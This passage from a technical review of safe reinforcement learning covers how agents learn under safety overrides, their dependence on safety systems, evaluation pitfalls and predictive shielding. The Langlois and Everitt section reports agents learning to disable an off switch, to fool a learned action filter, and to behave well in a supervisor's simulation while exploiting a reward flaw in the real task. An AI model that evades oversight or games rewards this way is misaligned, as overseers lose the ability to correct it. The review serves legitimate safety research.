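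$$0.1 \times 0.9 \times (-7) + 0.9 \times (-0.1) \times (-7) = 0.$$

If it holds the executed action, every entry is "up", and the average is

$$0.9 \times (-7) = -6.3.$$

So the robot becomes less likely to propose "up", the only action it ever executes in that cell. PPO first subtracts an estimate of the expected return, which would remove the effect if the estimate were exact. Errors in that estimate average out when the record is correct, but with this record they push the policy in an arbitrary direction. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect recording the executed action to work better with off-policy algorithms.

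### Which overrides the agent takes into account

Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not fully predict what the agent learns. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds to the standard model of reinforcement learning a rule $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ executes action $a$ in state $s$. A trigger and its detour together define one such rule. The agent observes the executed action, as in the second record above.

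Three of the four compared algorithms update the value of an action towards $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, but each assumes a different next action $a'$.

| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Overrides the agent takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best one | none |
| Virtual SARSA | one drawn from the task policy | none |
| Empirical SARSA | the one the agent executes | later ones, but not the present one |
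| Evolution strategies | none (they compare policies by total reward) | all |

Both versions of SARSA are on-policy, but one learns the same behaviour as Q-learning, which is off-policy. This contradicts an earlier hypothesis that agents ignore overrides because their learning is off-policy.

Whether an agent should ignore overrides depends on their purpose. In one test, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Agents trained with Empirical SARSA or evolution strategies learned to disable it, and the other two kinds left it alone. In another test, drinking whisky earned a small reward but made later actions partly random. The agents that had left the switch alone mistakenly drank the whisky. A designer who adds a detour usually wants the agent to ignore it, as those agents ignored the off switch, so that it does not look for ways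 round the trigger. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent did find a way round an override, by learning to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter.

In a third test, agents could earn more reward by evading a supervisor. The supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act for real, and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning agents tried to exploit the flaw in the real task and lost reward every time the supervisor caught them. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt prefer the Q-learning agents, despite their lower reward, because their attempts show the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

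The theory does not fully fit a strict detour, because the proof that Q-learning ignores overrides requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. If the detour never lets the robot enter the pit, "right" in cell 5 keeps its starting value and never reaches the −100 that the theorem predicts. The result also depends on which action the agent observes. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the agent observes the action it proposed rather than the one executed, the override becomes part of the environment's response, and Q-learning takes it into account. This happens in the first row of the corridor table.

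### An experiment with 880 agents

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested how much agents come to depend on a safety system. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm (PPO or SAC), intervention method and training configuration. One task was to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright. The others were to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, with a speed limit that tightened as the craft approached.

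Each of the four intervention methods combines one of two triggers with one of two responses. An "explicit" trigger uses a safe set that an engineer defined in advance, while an "implicit" trigger simulates the backup manoeuvre. A "simplex" system responds with the backup's action, which makes it a detour. An "active set-invariance filter" (ASIF) executes the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed.

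There were five training configurations:

- no safety system
- no safety system, with a penalty for breaking a safety limit
- a safety system, with the proposed action in the record
- the same, with a penalty for each intervention
- a safety system, with only the executed action in the record

The pendulum had only an implicit simplex system and no results for the second configuration. After training, each agent attempted its task 100 times with the safety system and 100 times without it. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if it does much worse without the system.

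The table gives results for PPO in two-dimensional docking, where the record held the agent's proposed action. The last column is the average number of steps per run on which the craft broke a safety limit when tested without the safety system. The last two rows are ranges because Hamilton and colleagues trained a separate group of agents without a safety system for each comparison.

| Safety system in training | Penalty | Docked with system, % | Docked without, % | Unsafe steps without |
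|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | none | 85 | 83 | 155 |
| Explicit simplex | intervention | 88 | 89 | 1 |
| Implicit simplex | none | 92 | 34 | 148 |
| Implicit simplex | intervention | 73 | 46 | 148 |
| Explicit ASIF | none | 96 | 23 | 127 |
| Explicit ASIF | intervention | 93 | 80 | 153 |
| Implicit ASIF | none | 96 | 19 | 115 |
| Implicit ASIF | intervention | 95 | 77 | 156 |
| No system | none | 49–73 | 20–47 | 126–144 |
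| No system | broken limit | 67–91 | 68–93 | 1 |

Agents often, but not always, come to depend on the safety system. With an implicit simplex system and no penalty, the share of successful dockings fell from 92 to 34 per cent when the system was turned off. In three dimensions, it fell from 50 to 44 per cent without a penalty and rose from 89 to 92 per cent with one. On the pendulum, PPO agents whose training data recorded the action they proposed succeeded every time, with or without the system. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a safety system always carries a risk of dependence, which varies with the random seed.

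The docking rate is a misleading measure of that risk. Without the detour system, the agents in the first row docked almost as often as with it, but they broke the safety limits on about two thirds of their steps.

A drop in success when the safety system is removed also doesn't prove that training with it caused the drop. In the comparison group for the implicit simplex system, agents that had never trained with any safety system docked in 73 per cent of tests with it and 27 per cent without it. Agents that had trained with it docked in 34 per cent of tests without it. They had probably never learned to keep to safe speeds, rather than learned and then forgotten.

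An intervention penalty helped less reliably than the corridor example suggests, possibly because it was small. In the docking tasks, each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001. With the implicit simplex system, agents trained with the penalty still triggered about 108 interventions per run, for a total penalty of 0.11, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. The penalty for exceeding the maximum speed was at least 0.1 per step. Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the intervention penalty, so its effect on dependence remains untested.

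They rate the explicit simplex system best of the four. The intervention method should not have affected the agents trained without any system, yet the share that docked without the system ranged from 20 to 47 per cent across the four groups, and from 68 to 93 per cent with a penalty for broken limits. Differences of 20 points between methods could therefore be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the difference between one unsafe step and about 150.

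PPO agents performed very poorly when only the executed action was stored. In two-dimensional docking, they succeeded in at most 2.3 per cent of tests even with the safety system on. On the pendulum, they lasted an average of 65 of 200 steps without it, whereas SAC agents with the same kind of record lasted all 200. This agrees with the calculation for cell 5, but it is weak evidence about on-policy learning in general. On the pendulum, PPO had a discount factor of zero, so it was trained to maximise only the immediate reward, while SAC had a discount factor of 0.99. The docking tasks don't allow a fair comparison either, because SAC rarely docked at all and the tasks' designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

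The agents that trained without a safety system but were penalised for breaking the limits were consistently among the best. Hamilton and colleagues therefore favour a penalty over a safety system when violations in training do no harm, as in a simulator. They recommend a safety system with an intervention penalty when violations are unacceptable.

### Treating an intervention as the end of the run

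A stronger remedy is to hide the detour's success from the agent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) does this with an algorithm called SAILR. The machine executes the detour, but the training record gives the proposed action a reward of −1 and ends the run at that point. Because the agent never sees the detour succeed, it doesn't learn to rely on it. Any ordinary learning algorithm can train on this record.

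In the corridor, this would teach the robot to head for the pit, because going round incurs a total penalty of 7, whereas triggering the detour would incur a penalty of 1 and end the run. SAILR prevents this by requiring ordinary rewards to be between 0 and 1, so that the robot never gains reward by ending a run early. Hamilton and colleagues similarly added 5 to every reward in the pendulum task, because an agent that mostly receives negative rewards may learn to end the episode as fast as it can.

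SAILR's trigger compares the proposed action with the detour. It fires if

$$\bar{Q}(s, a) - \bar{Q}(s, \mu) > \eta,$$

where $\mu$ is the detour, $\eta$ is a threshold, and $\bar{Q}$ estimates the discounted probability of harm if the detour takes over after the next action. A risk critic with a fixed threshold would also fire in states where the detour could not prevent the harm. SAILR leaves the agent in control there, since it has nothing better to offer.

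Wagener and colleagues prove two guarantees for the learned policy after the designer removes the detour. Let $\varepsilon$ be how far the policy falls short of the best return in the altered problem. Compared with any other policy $\pi^*$, the learned one loses at most

$$\frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon$$

in return, where $P$ is the discounted probability that $\pi^*$ would have triggered an intervention. Its discounted probability of harm is at most

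$$\bar{Q}(s_0, \mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon,$$

where the first term is the detour's own estimated risk from the start and $\sigma$ allows for errors in $\bar{Q}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy would trigger an intervention with probability 0.01, the first bound allows a loss of 2. The second bound is more fragile, because an error of only 0.001 in $\sigma$ adds 0.1 to the permitted probability of harm.

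The proof also requires at least one permitted action in every state where the trigger can fire. Otherwise the agent may accept the −1 because the rewards it collects on the way outweigh it.

In simulation, Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot whose predefined detour was braking, and on a half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot that had to keep one of its links within a height range. SAILR violated the limits far less often during training than three methods that learn under safety constraints. One trigger for the half-cheetah used only the predicted height after the next action. It prevented every violation in training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the detour. Wagener and colleagues suspect this happened because the trigger left some states with no permitted action. Triggers that predicted several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe.

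### Leaving the detour's steps out of the update

Another approach is for the policy to learn only from the steps it controlled. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues tried this in *The Actor-Advisor* (2019) with a simulated robot on a square table. The robot received a reward of 100 for reaching a charging station in the middle and facing the right way, and a penalty of 50 for falling off. Each forward move covered only a two-hundredth of the table's width, so random exploration seldom found the station. Near an edge, a predefined detour made the robot turn until it no longer faced the drop.

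Their method multiplies the task policy's probabilities $\pi^L$ by those of an adviser, $\pi^E$, and rescales the result:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi^L(a \mid s)\,\pi^E(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b} \pi^L(b \mid s)\,\pi^E(b \mid s)}.$$

The agent picks its action from this mixture and computes the gradient from it. If the adviser gives equal weight to every action, the mixture is the task policy. If the detour allows only one action, that action has probability 1 whatever probability the task policy gives it, so $\log \pi = 0$, the gradient is zero, and that step does not update the task policy's parameters.

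Over eight runs, this agent learned better than one whose actions the detour overrode but whose gradient used only the task policy. An agent with no help learned slowly. However, both assisted agents also had a second rule that turned the robot the right way near the station, so comparing them with the unassisted agent does not isolate the effect of the safety manoeuvre.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, prove a more general result for detours that last many steps. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of states in which the task policy is in control. The gradient of the return that the agent and its detour earn together is

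$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t:\,s_t \in \mathcal{M}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\,G\Big].$$

The sum skips every step on which the detour acts, because the detour does not depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$. The agent therefore gets no update for what it would have done during the detour. The return $G$ still covers the entire run, so the agent learns which earlier choices led to a long or failed detour.

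The usual correction for data from another policy is to weight each action by its probability under the task policy divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. A predefined detour always picks the same action in a given state, so with continuous actions it has no probability density to divide by, and the correction is undefined. Leaving out the steps where the detour chose the action avoids this problem.

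How much it matters to leave out the detour steps depends on which action the record holds. If it holds the detour's action, leaving these steps out removes a bias like the −6.3 in cell 5. Daneshmand and colleagues also count crediting the agent's proposed action as a source of bias. But if the trigger depends only on the state, the proposed action doesn't affect what happens next. Such steps then average to zero in an ideal policy gradient, and leaving them out removes noise.

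The theorem does not cover triggers that depend on the proposed action. In cell 5, only the runs in which the robot proposed "up" would count, and their average adjustment is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (-7) = -0.63$ when it should be zero. Many triggers in use, including risk critics and model predictive shielding, depend on the proposed action.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated walking or running robots, with ten seeds each. A recovery policy took over whenever the robot's height or tilt left a set region, which grew during training. The robots fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often during training than with PPO alone, and their final reward was as high or higher. The hardest case was Ant, a four-legged robot whose recovery policy failed in 8.7 per cent of interventions. SafeExplorer, which leaves out the detour's steps, reached the target reward there on all ten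 seeds. A version that included those steps reached it on two, and none of the five other methods reached it.

Leaving steps out means the policy never learns what to do in the states the detour handles. SafeExplorer adds a separate term that trains the policy to imitate the recovery actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded. This raised the reward by 2,524 on Ant and by 1,036 on a simulated Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot, and lowered it slightly on the third machine.

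Even so, Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the recovery policy stays active after training. They bound the difference between the agent's return with and without it by

$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\beta$ is the discounted share of time that the task policy alone would spend outside the safe region. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is informative only if $\beta$ is below 1 per cent, and the agent cannot measure $\beta$ while the recovery policy keeps intervening. The fall counts also take a working recovery policy as given. In these experiments it was itself a learned policy, which Daneshmand and colleagues had trained beforehand for each robot.

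## How should a detour scheme be tested?

A test of a detour scheme should measure more than collisions, because an agent that never moves never hits a stationary obstacle. Some published schemes avoid failures largely by stopping the agent. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested shields, which are programs that block an agent's unsafe actions, on simulated agents with unreliable perception. On a grid where the agent had to avoid obstacles and keep enough fuel, one shield had no failures in 200 runs, but every run ended with the shield blocking all the agent's actions. At its most permissive settings, a simpler shield never blocked all the agent's actions, and it failed in 3 to 4.5 per cent of runs.

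### What each measure hides

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in training | Collisions before learning ends | A policy that is unsafe without the detour |
| Collisions in use | Share of test runs with a collision | An agent that hardly moves |
| Arrival rate | Share of runs that reach the goal | Collisions on the way |
| Return | Total reward per run | Collisions, if the task pays more than they cost |
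| Interventions | Steps per run on which the detour acts | Dangers that the trigger missed |
| Added path length | Distance beyond the shortest safe route | Runs that never arrive |
| Time stuck | Share of the run without progress | Loops, if it counts only standing still |
| Computing time | Time needed to choose an action | Rare slow decisions, if it is an average |

An arrival rate doesn't show whether an agent hit anything on the way. *Successful but Unsafe* tested six published navigation agents and found that 38.5 to 56.8 per cent of their successful runs included contact with an obstacle. Return can be just as misleading. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared two agents that had to visit as many goals as possible among hazards. In the episode shown, the agent that ignored safety cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while the other went round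 most of the hazards and reached 31.

A low intervention count is good only if the trigger works. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a shield that never interferes always exists, but that it is generally not correct. Studies also count interventions differently. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines the intervention rate as

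$$\text{IR} = \Pr_{s \sim d}\big[\pi(s) \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)\big],$$

where $d$ is the distribution of states that the agent visits with the shield on, $\pi(s)$ is the proposed action and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains the permitted ones. This counts rejected proposals. In the corridor, the trigger rejects one proposal in a run of 11 moves, but the detour then controls four moves. The intervention rate is 9 per cent by one count and 36 per cent by the other.

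Average path length can increase because a detour scheme lets the agent complete harder layouts. Suppose a task policy completes only the 50 easy layouts out of 100, with paths of 10 m, and adding a detour lets it complete the 50 hard ones as well, with paths of 20 m. The average path grows from 10 to 15 m, although no route became longer. A fair comparison of path lengths uses only layouts that both versions complete, and reports the arrival rate alongside them. Path length also leaves out factors such as energy use. Recovery regret, the return lost by taking the detour's action instead of the best one, includes them if the reward does.

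### What counts as a collision

How the simulator handles contact can affect whether a detour looks useful. In the navigation tests of *Successful but Unsafe*, an agent that walks into a wall normally slides along it. When the simulator blocked such moves instead, the six agents' success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. The benchmark's own detour, a turn away from the obstacle, left the success rate unchanged with sliding but raised it by 6.9 to 29.3 points for five agents with blocking.

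Results also depend on how collisions are counted. An agent that presses against a wall for 20 steps has 20 collision steps but only one collision event. With blocking, the detour removed 62 to 98 per cent of collision steps. Part of the detour works by remembering where the agent got stuck, so that part can prevent further contacts only after a first one. With sliding, the share of successful runs without any contact rose by only 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points.

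Some benchmarks judge safety by a cost added up over the run. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. If each step of contact adds 1 to the cost, a policy that touches obstacles on 24 steps per episode counts as safe. This threshold is reasonable for comparing learning algorithms, but it is a poor test of a detour meant to prevent the first collision.

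### The trade-off between collisions and detour length

Most schemes have a setting that trades safety for progress, so a single result shows one point on a curve. Hahn, Feld and Schroter (2020), in *Predictive Collision Management for Time and Risk Dependent Path Planning*, measured a whole curve. Their simulated agent travelled to 1,000 random destinations among eight moving obstacles. It predicted the obstacles' movements and chose the route with the lowest total cost, where each segment cost

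$$c = l + r\,k.$$

Here $l$ is the segment's length, $k$ is the estimated collision risk, and $r$ sets how much weight the agent gives that risk. In this study, a "collision" is a critical situation in which a local avoidance manoeuvre would have to take over, not a crash. The curve therefore shows how much farther the agent must travel to avoid needing such a manoeuvre. The last column divides the extra distance by the number of situations avoided, both relative to the row above.

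| $r$ | Critical situations | Added distance, % | Extra distance per situation avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 184 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 138 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 97 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 37 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 32 | 5.2 | 73 |
| 100 | 12 | 21.0 | 135 |
| 500 | 5 | 39.1 | 443 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 48.9 | none avoided |

Avoiding the first 80 per cent of the critical situations adds little distance, but avoiding the rest adds a great deal. If one critical situation is as bad as 100 extra units of distance, the best setting in the table is $r = 10$, because the next setting adds 135 units for each further situation avoided.

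At $r = 1{,}000$ the agent travelled further and met more critical situations. Hahn and colleagues attribute the increase to obstacles that the agent met only because of its long detours. This is plausible, but a difference between five and ten events could easily be chance.

They also tested a simpler predictor, which gave one expected position per obstacle instead of a spread of probabilities. At $r = 1$ it did slightly better, with 134 critical situations for 0.3 per cent of added distance, but it never had fewer than 77 critical situations, however high they set $r$. Which predictor is better depends on how long a detour the designer will accept, so a test at only one value of $r$ could have favoured either.

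### Testing the parts separately

A scheme can fail because of the task policy, the trigger, the detour or the return rule. Four tests help to separate them. In the corridor, with a task policy that always proposes "right", they give these results:

| Test | Falls into the pit | Reaches the station |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | yes | no |
| Detour alone, from cell 5 | no | no, its four moves end in cell 7, then it drives on to cell 8 and parks |
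| Both together | no | yes, in 11 moves |
| Trained policy with the detour removed | depends on what it learned | depends on what it learned |

The detour should run alone from the states in which the trigger fires, since it has to handle those states. Its collision rate there is $q$ in the threshold formula $p > q + d/C$. If the detour is safe alone but the combined system still collides, the trigger may be firing too late or missing dangers, or the return rule may be handing back control too early.

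Testing the agent without the detour shows whether its policy has learned to avoid the danger. With the detour on, a corridor robot that has learned nothing about the pit reaches the station in 11 moves, the same number as one that has learned to go round it. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes come to depend on a safety system. They also tested agents trained without the system, both with it on and with it off, to separate its effect on learning from its effect during use.

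In *Single-step Options for Adversary Driving*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2019) ran three of these four tests on a simulated car that had to reach the rightmost lane. They compared a hand-written planner, a reinforcement-learning agent, and an agent that could call the planner at any step.

| Controller | Collision, % | Reached the lane, % | Neither, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 14.2 | 69.4 | 16.4 |
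| Learner alone | 6.0 | 70.1 | 23.9 |
| Learner with planner | 2.1 | 85.0 | 12.9 |

The learner and planner together did better than either one alone at a similar average speed, so neither part alone explains the result. The runs labelled "neither" ended because the car came within two metres of another vehicle or ran out of time, and a table of collisions alone would omit them. The learner decided when to use the planner, so the experiment does not test a separate trigger. It also does not show how the trained agent would drive with the planner removed.

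### Making each part fail on purpose

Ordinary test runs may never exercise the weak points of a scheme, so the tester has to create faults.

**Missed triggers.** The robot from the simplex example starts braking 11.4 m from the wall, which leaves room for only one step of the worst possible acceleration. If the trigger misses one check in that case, the robot hits the wall. To stop in time after one missed check, it would have to start braking at 12.9 m. A test should suppress the trigger both at random and for several steps in a row, because a fault such as a dirty sensor can persist across steps.

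**False alarms** can endanger the robot as well as slow it down. If the corridor trigger fires one cell too early, in cell 4, the detour "up, right, right, down" takes the robot into the pit. The tester should trigger the detour at random in safe states and count collisions as well as lost time.

Most simulators pause while the program computes, so a slow safety check causes no collisions. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* reports crashes and the computing overhead during training in separate tables, so the overhead is at least visible. A stricter test keeps the simulated world moving during the computation. At 10 m/s, the agent travels two metres during a 0.2 s check.

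A detour scheme should be tested on changed machines and layouts. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall et al., 2021) provides repeatable disturbances to a robot's controls, measurements and inertia, so every method can be tested under the same ones. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained agents to cross a bridge over lava and then moved the bridge by one cell. The two learning algorithms averaged returns of −72.5 and −78.5 on the new layout, although reaching the goal earns 50. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode, a failure that counting falls into the lava would miss.

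**Adversarial obstacles.** Random traffic is a weak test. In the driving test above, called "adversary driving", the other cars changed lanes at random without checking for space, but they did not try to hit anyone. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an adversary that tries to catch the agent. Without a shield, the number of catches kept rising throughout training, while the shielded agent learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The shield's calculation already covered the worst this adversary could do, so a harder test would include a move it left out.

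An opponent can exploit a predictable detour. In one of the gridworld tasks from Leike and colleagues, an opponent puts the reward in whichever of two boxes it thinks the agent is less likely to choose, so the agent has to choose at random to do well. Similarly, an obstacle that has learned that a robot always dodges right can wait for it there.

Scarbro and Mangal tested shields against random perception errors and against adversarial ones, found by searching for the errors that caused the most failures. In a simulated aircraft-taxiing task, their most cautious shield failed in 25.5 per cent of runs with random errors and 27 per cent with adversarial errors. With 200 runs each, that difference could be due to chance. But the share of runs in which the aircraft got stuck rose from 21.5 to 34.5 per cent. The main effect of the adversarial errors was to stop the aircraft, which a failure count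 would not show.

### How many runs are enough?

If the true collision rate is $p$ per episode, the probability of seeing no collision in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate for which this probability is still at least 5 per cent is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a tester sees no collisions in 300 episodes, the collision rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. One collision raises that limit to 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to 2.1 per cent. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a collision. These are one-sided limits from the Clopper-Pearson method. Scarbro and Mangal use the two-sided version for their perception errors because it is valid for any sample size. It gives a limit of 1.2 per cent for 300 episodes without a collision.

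Test runs are more informative if they start in critical states. Suppose that one episode in 100 reaches a critical state. If the detour has no collisions in 300 runs started there, its failure rate in such states is below about 1 per cent, or about one collision in 10,000 ordinary episodes. This estimate holds only if the starting states resemble those the agent would reach in ordinary episodes and the trigger detects all the dangerous ones.

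Comparing two schemes takes more data. To detect a fall in the collision rate from 2 to 1 per cent with 80 per cent probability, a tester needs about 2,300 independent episodes per scheme. It helps to pair the episodes, as *Successful but Unsafe* did by running each agent with and without the detour on the same episodes, in the same order and with the same random seed. A paired test of collisions then uses only the episodes in which one version collides and the other does not. If 12 of these collisions happen without the detour and two with it, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only 1.3 per cent of the time.

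All these runs test one trained policy. Training again with a different random seed may produce a worse one. By the same formula, if ten training runs all produce safe policies, up to 26 per cent of future training runs could still produce an unsafe one. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of their methods with 20 seeds and measured how precisely fewer seeds would have estimated the average score. The 95 per cent interval was about ±90 per cent of the average with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five, and it shrank slowly after that. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first runs happened to have similar scores.

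Leike and colleagues trained with 20 seeds and removed the worst quarter of the runs because one algorithm was unstable. Removing those runs makes learning curves easier to read, but it would be a serious mistake when testing a detour, because the worst runs matter most.

### Unfair comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published safe-learning studies from their original code and found three ways in which the comparisons favoured the safe method:

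- **Easier starting states.** Only the safe method started from a restricted set of states, while the ordinary agent had to learn from a wider range.
- **Learning after a crash.** The ordinary agent had to go on after a crash, and so had to learn how to recover from something that no real machine could recover from.
- **One-sided tuning.** The researchers tuned the learning settings of their own method and left the baseline's at their defaults.

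When they corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. This is a strong charge, and other results make it believable.

The shielded agent and the ordinary agent should start from the same states. A shield's proof usually requires a safe start, so testers may restrict the shielded agent to safe starting states. If 5 per cent of the ordinary agent's starting states are supercritical, it may collide in 5 per cent of runs even with a perfect policy. The same policy would have no collisions if it started only from the restricted set.

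Whether a run should end at a violation depends on the kind of violation. A car that breaks a speed limit can slow down again, so the run can continue, but a crash should end it. Zhang and colleagues removed the early stop from their driving benchmark because agents that stopped at every violation failed to learn useful skills. They removed it for all the methods, so the change does not favour one in the way Hamilton and colleagues describe. However, Recovery RL's risk formula assumes that a violation ends the run, so the benchmark tested that method under conditions that did not meet the formula's assumption.

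Tuning can change which method looks best. On a task in which a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues adjusted one general learning setting, which limits how much the policy can change in each update. The rewards of three safe-learning methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, overtaking the method that had been ahead. A researcher who tuned only one of the three could have made it look more than twice as good as the other two.

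A detour can also give the agent an extra action, such as the waiting move in the grid experiments by Entezami and colleagues. The baseline should have every action the detour can use.

### Benchmark suites

Early benchmarks used small grids, and most later ones use simulated physics. *AI Safety Gridworlds* has eight problems on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. In the one closest to detours, a robot has to cross an island without entering the water, and the benchmark counts its steps into the water during training. Both algorithms tested learned the route, but only after more than 100 steps into the water.

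OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) introduced simulated robots that earn a reward for a task and a separate cost for touching hazards. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is now the most widely used suite of this kind. Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive also separate reward from cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains agents on recorded runs of tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and these two. An agent that learns only from recordings has no collisions of its own during training, so testing it cannot show whether a detour makes learning safer.

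| Suite | Tasks | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Small grids | Return, a hidden score for intended behaviour, steps into water in training |
| *safe-control-gym* | Robot control with disturbances | Control performance, safety, amount of data needed |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Running and circling within limits | Return, cost of leaving the safe region or speeding |
| MetaDrive | Driving in traffic | Return, cost of collisions and leaving the road |
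| *Safety-Gymnasium* | Navigation among hazards, running below a speed limit | Return, cost |
| *CRAX* | Navigation, walking and reaching at three levels of difficulty | Return, cost, violations in training |
| *Successful but Unsafe* | Following route instructions indoors | Arrival, path efficiency, collision steps and events, clearance, getting stuck |

Reward and cost do not include interventions, added path length or the detour's computing time, so anyone testing a detour in these suites has to record them separately. *Successful but Unsafe* comes closest to a full set of measures, but its obstacles do not move and its agents do not learn during the test.

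Computing time no longer justifies small tests. Hamilton and colleagues ran 100 test episodes per agent, Tomilin and colleagues averaged over 128, and Scarbro and Mangal used 200 per setting. *CRAX* simulates about a million steps per second on its faster tasks, so 30,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about 30 seconds, plus the time the agent and its detour take to choose actions. The same episodes would take between 25 minutes and three hours at the 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second that *Safety-Gymnasium* reached on the same hardware.

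## Is it better to plan the detour on the spot?

A predefined detour takes the agent out of danger without regard to its task, so it may stop a robot in front of an obstacle that the robot could have driven round. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) produced this failure on a small grid in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent with a clear path to its goal, then placed four obstacles across it. A shield that replaced each unsafe move with "stop" prevented every collision, but the agent stood in front of the obstacles for ever, although there was a way round. An agent with a planner could instead search for a manoeuvre each time the trigger fires.

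### Recovery regret

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure what a detour costs the task. Their measure, recovery regret, is the expected return lost by taking the detour's action instead of the best action in the states where the detour is used:

$$\text{RR} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\Big[I(s)\,\big(V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \mu(s))\big)\Big].$$

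Here $\rho$ describes how often the agent visits each state, with less weight on later visits, and $I(s)$ is 1 if the trigger fires in $s$ and 0 otherwise. $V^*(s)$ is the best return attainable from $s$. $Q^*(s, \mu(s))$ is the return from taking the detour's action $\mu(s)$ once and acting optimally afterwards.

Suppose the corridor robot's detour is to stand still for one step, which costs 1 like any other step, and the robot stands still on 50 of its first 60 steps. After each halt it is in the same cell with one more step spent, so $V^*$ exceeds $Q^*$ by 1. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 to weight all 60 steps equally,

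$$\text{RR} = \tfrac{50}{60} \times 1 \approx 0.83.$$

The detour round the pit controls four of the 11 moves but has no recovery regret, because "up" is the best action in cell 5. Stepping back is worse than standing still. It is worth −9 in cell 5 instead of −7, so a robot that loops between cells 5 and 4 loses 2 on every second step, an average of 1 per step.

The regret measure assumes optimal behaviour after each detour action, so a robot that stays in cell 5 forever has a regret of only about 1, although it never arrives. The measure also uses $V^*$, the best return from any policy, including a risky one. If the robot can jump the pit, $V^*$ in cell 5 is −5.95, and the safe way round has a regret of 1.05.

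### How dynamic model predictive shielding works

Banerjee and colleagues keep the trigger of Bastani's model predictive shielding, which simulates the predefined detour before every action, and change what happens when it fires. At each step, their method, dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS), does the following:

1. Apply Bastani's check to the task policy's proposed action, and execute the action if it passes.
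2. Otherwise, search for the sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_n$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i R(s_i, a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n).$$

3. During the search, discard every sequence that passes through a state from which the predefined detour would fail.
4. Execute the first action of the best sequence, then start again from the new state.
5. If the search finds no permitted sequence, execute the predefined detour.

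The sum counts the rewards of the next $n$ steps, and $Q$, which the agent learns along with its task policy, estimates the rewards after that. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle the agent can pass on either side. The two routes earn similar rewards within the planner's horizon, but the right one later leads into a puddle, which lowers the return. The planner picks the left route because $Q$ is higher there.

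A bad plan can waste time, but it cannot cause a collision if the model is right. Each planned action leads to a recoverable state, so Bastani's inductive proof still holds.

Banerjee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples actions, simulates their results and extends the most promising branches. Their planner samples ten actions in a state and keeps those that lead to a recoverable state. It repeats this for 100 states, so it examines about 1,000 next states per decision. A complete tree with ten branches at each of five steps would contain 111,110 states.

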